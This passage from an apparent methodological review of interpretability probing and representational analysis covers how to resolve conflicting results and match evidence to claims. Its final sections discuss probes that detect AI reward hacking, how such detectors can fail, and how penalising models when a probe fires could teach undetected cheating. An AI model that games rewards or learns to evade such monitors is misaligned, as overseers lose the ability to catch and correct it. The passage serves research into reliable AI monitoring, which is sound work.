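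In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure partly reflects word choice. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for stated assumptions instead. None of the 10 papers they audited had a section on the assumptions that its causal claims required, and a larger check of 30 papers found the same. A missing section is weak evidence, since authors can state assumptions elsewhere. But Lin and Liu also found that papers often presented a good score on some validation measure as support for a causal claim without explaining why the score would support it.

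*Case Study* grades all claims on a single scale. A claim supported only by probing is "Proposed", and an intervention can raise it to "Causally suggestive". To become "Mechanistically supported", the claim needs control tasks, an intervention and agreement between methods. The review also treats a failed probe as more informative than a successful one. The Othello network is a counterexample, as linear probes failed there because of how the researchers had labelled the discs. A single scale also doesn't suit questions that need only a good decoding experiment, such as whether a speech model's activations reveal the speaker.

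### Working through a disagreement

Suppose one team reports that a probe at layer 20 of a model detects truth with an AUROC of 0.95. Another team reports an RSA score of 0.05 for truth in the same model and concludes that the model doesn't represent truth.

The teams should first write down the quantity each tool estimates. The probe's score depends on a single direction, while the RSA score depends on the distances between all the statements. Both numbers can be correct, as with property B in the four-point example, and then the only mistake is the second team's conclusion. The disagreement is more serious if both teams meant to measure the same quantity.

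Next, the two teams should run both tools on the same saved activations, from the same inputs and layer. They should also use the same pooling, which is how the activations of many tokens are reduced to one vector, such as by taking the last token or the average. If either team searches for the best layer, it should choose the layer using data kept separate from the fitting and test data. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) fits probes on 80% of the training data, chooses the layer on the other 20%, and uses the test data only once. If the disagreement disappears at this stage, the inputs or the processing caused it.

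An AUROC of 0.95 and an RSA score of 0.05 are on different scales, so each needs its own null distribution. The teams can shuffle the truth labels many times and repeat each analysis, including any search for the best layer. If shuffled labels almost never give an RSA score above 0.01, then 0.05 is a small but real effect. It also helps to compare the probe with a classifier given only the text. If that classifier also reaches 0.95, the probe's score isn't evidence that the model has computed anything about truth.

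Researchers should then repeat both analyses with other prompts and random seeds. Noël found that rewording the prompts could reverse a trend across models, so one set of prompts gives only one of a wide range of possible results. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) compares four families of interpretability methods and marks only probing as clearly reproducible. That seems generous, because a probe's accuracy is often much easier to reproduce than its direction.

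If the tools still disagree, the teams can test them on cases where the answer is known. They could train a model on data with a known structure, but if a tool then fails to find that structure, the model may have learned something else. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by also constructing artificial activations without a model and running the same analysis on them. When these activations contained a known overlap between two kinds of information, the analysis detected it in 89% of runs with 2,048 dimensions. The second team could similarly construct activations that contain a weak truth signal. If RSA misses a signal that a probe finds with an AUROC of 0.95, a low RSA score is no evidence that truth is absent.

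Artificial activations are simpler than real ones, so a model with a planted property is still a useful second test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tries ten linear probes on such a model.

Interventions come last because they test whether the model also uses truth at this layer. The teams could swap activations along the truth direction between true and false statements and check whether the answers change as predicted. They would need to compare the results with swaps along random directions and check that the swap doesn't change other properties. A successful swap wouldn't raise the RSA score or show that it was wrong.

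### Matching the evidence to the claim

Not every finding needs all of these checks. Some common claims need the following evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable here | A stated kind of probe beats shuffled labels on new inputs | High accuracy at a layer chosen with the test data |
| The activations are arranged by the property | A geometric score beats its null, holds for other inputs, and comes with a stated scaling of the dimensions | A plot of two principal components for one set of inputs |
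| The model uses the property | A targeted change moves the output as predicted, more than random changes do, and leaves other properties alone | A push along a direction chosen because it changes the output |
| One model represents the property more strongly than another | The same procedure on both models, a null for each, and a difference that holds across many prompts | A higher score with one set of prompts |

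A claim that the network computes a property, rather than that the property is already present in the words, also needs a comparison with a network with random weights or with a baseline that uses only the text. Comparisons between models are the hardest to validate, because models differ in width, depth, tokenisation and chat template, and any of these can favour some models over others.

### Agreement can come from a shared bias

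Agreement between tools is not enough to validate a finding, because tools can agree by making the same mistake. In Klein's restaurant experiment, 37 of the 70 ordinary probes trained on Qwen came within 0.01 of the best AUROC. These 37 came from different layers and recipes, but reversing the opinion of the food moved every one of their service scores by at least 46% of the gap between the classes. They had all learned from data in which good food and good service went together.

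Geometric measures can share a bias too. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) notes that researchers compare languages inside a model using methods that have mostly been developed and tested in isolation. It also warns that anisotropy, the tendency of activations to crowd around a few directions, distorts geometric analyses. Several measures could therefore agree because the same few directions dominate all of them.

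Campbell and Fiske anticipated part of this objection. They treat the independence of two methods as a matter of degree, and they compare agreement on a trait with the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. In the invented table, those correlations are 0.05. If both tools responded to the length of a statement regardless of the concept, those correlations would be high too, and the 0.70 agreement would be weaker evidence.

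This defence works only if the table includes a concept that exposes the bias. A table with service and food would probably reveal the problem in Klein's probes, because one probe's service score would correlate with another's food score even on balanced reviews. A table with service and review length would not reveal it. Klein acknowledges that each experiment tests only the properties the researcher thought to name.

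The objection therefore limits what agreement can prove and affects which tools are worth comparing. Two methods fitted to the same examples provide little independent confirmation. Agreement is stronger evidence when the tools are built from different data, or when one is a probe and the other an intervention, because a confound in one is then less likely to appear in the other.

### When a probe is only a detector

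A more practical objection is that many people who use probes need a warning that is usually right, not a true account of the model. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, makes a strong case for such probes in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026). Reward hacking means earning a reward through a shortcut, such as copying the answer key, instead of doing the task. Its researchers built a difference-in-means direction from simple synthetic examples of code. They report that probes for this signal generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models reading the agent's written reasoning miss.

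If the aim is to pause a training run when the agent cheats, the probe should be judged by how often it is right on new runs. It doesn't matter whether cheating accounts for much of the variance or whether the model uses the probe's direction. The objection is correct about that, and a detector shouldn't have to meet the standard for a claim that the model uses the direction.

Accuracy on new runs is hard to establish, partly because it depends on how common cheating is. Goodfire reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. That count includes reasoning about hidden tests and reproducing memorised solutions. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. About 95% of its warnings are correct if half of all runs involve hacking, but only about 15% are correct if 1% of runs do.

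New runs can also differ from the test runs in ways that break the probe. Joshi and colleagues reply to the practical view by arguing that success on a test is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the probe would pass the test but fail in real use. One such explanation for a reward-hacking probe is that it detects talk of cheating. Goodfire's researchers interpret their signal by listing the internet texts that activate it most strongly, including one about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests and another about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information. These texts support the view that the signal concerns cheating, but the people who wrote them were describing cheating, not doing it. A detector, like a scientific claim, needs discriminant evidence, in this case that it distinguishes cheating from talk of cheating. A useful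 test would therefore include honest agents that report a broken test or discuss a possible exploit and decline to use it.

Goodfire's title claims that models "know" when they are reward hacking, but a detector can work without this being true. The probe could predict cheating perfectly by picking up features of the task, such as an exposed answer key, even if the model didn't classify its own behaviour as cheating. Comparing runs on the same task in which the agent did and didn't cheat would help to separate these possibilities. Changing the probed signal during a run would then test whether the agent's behaviour depends on it.

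Using a detector can also change the model it monitors. Goodfire suggests using its probes to find and fix training tasks that encourage cheating, but the model would still learn from any hacks the probes missed. If developers also penalised the model whenever a probe fired, they would reward it for cheating in ways the probe doesn't detect. When the small text classifier was trained against a linear probe, the probe's accuracy fell to chance, though the classifier still identified countries correctly. A probe's accuracy before such training therefore doesn't show how accurate it will be afterwards, and developers would have to retest it on new examples of cheating that they had identified without using it.
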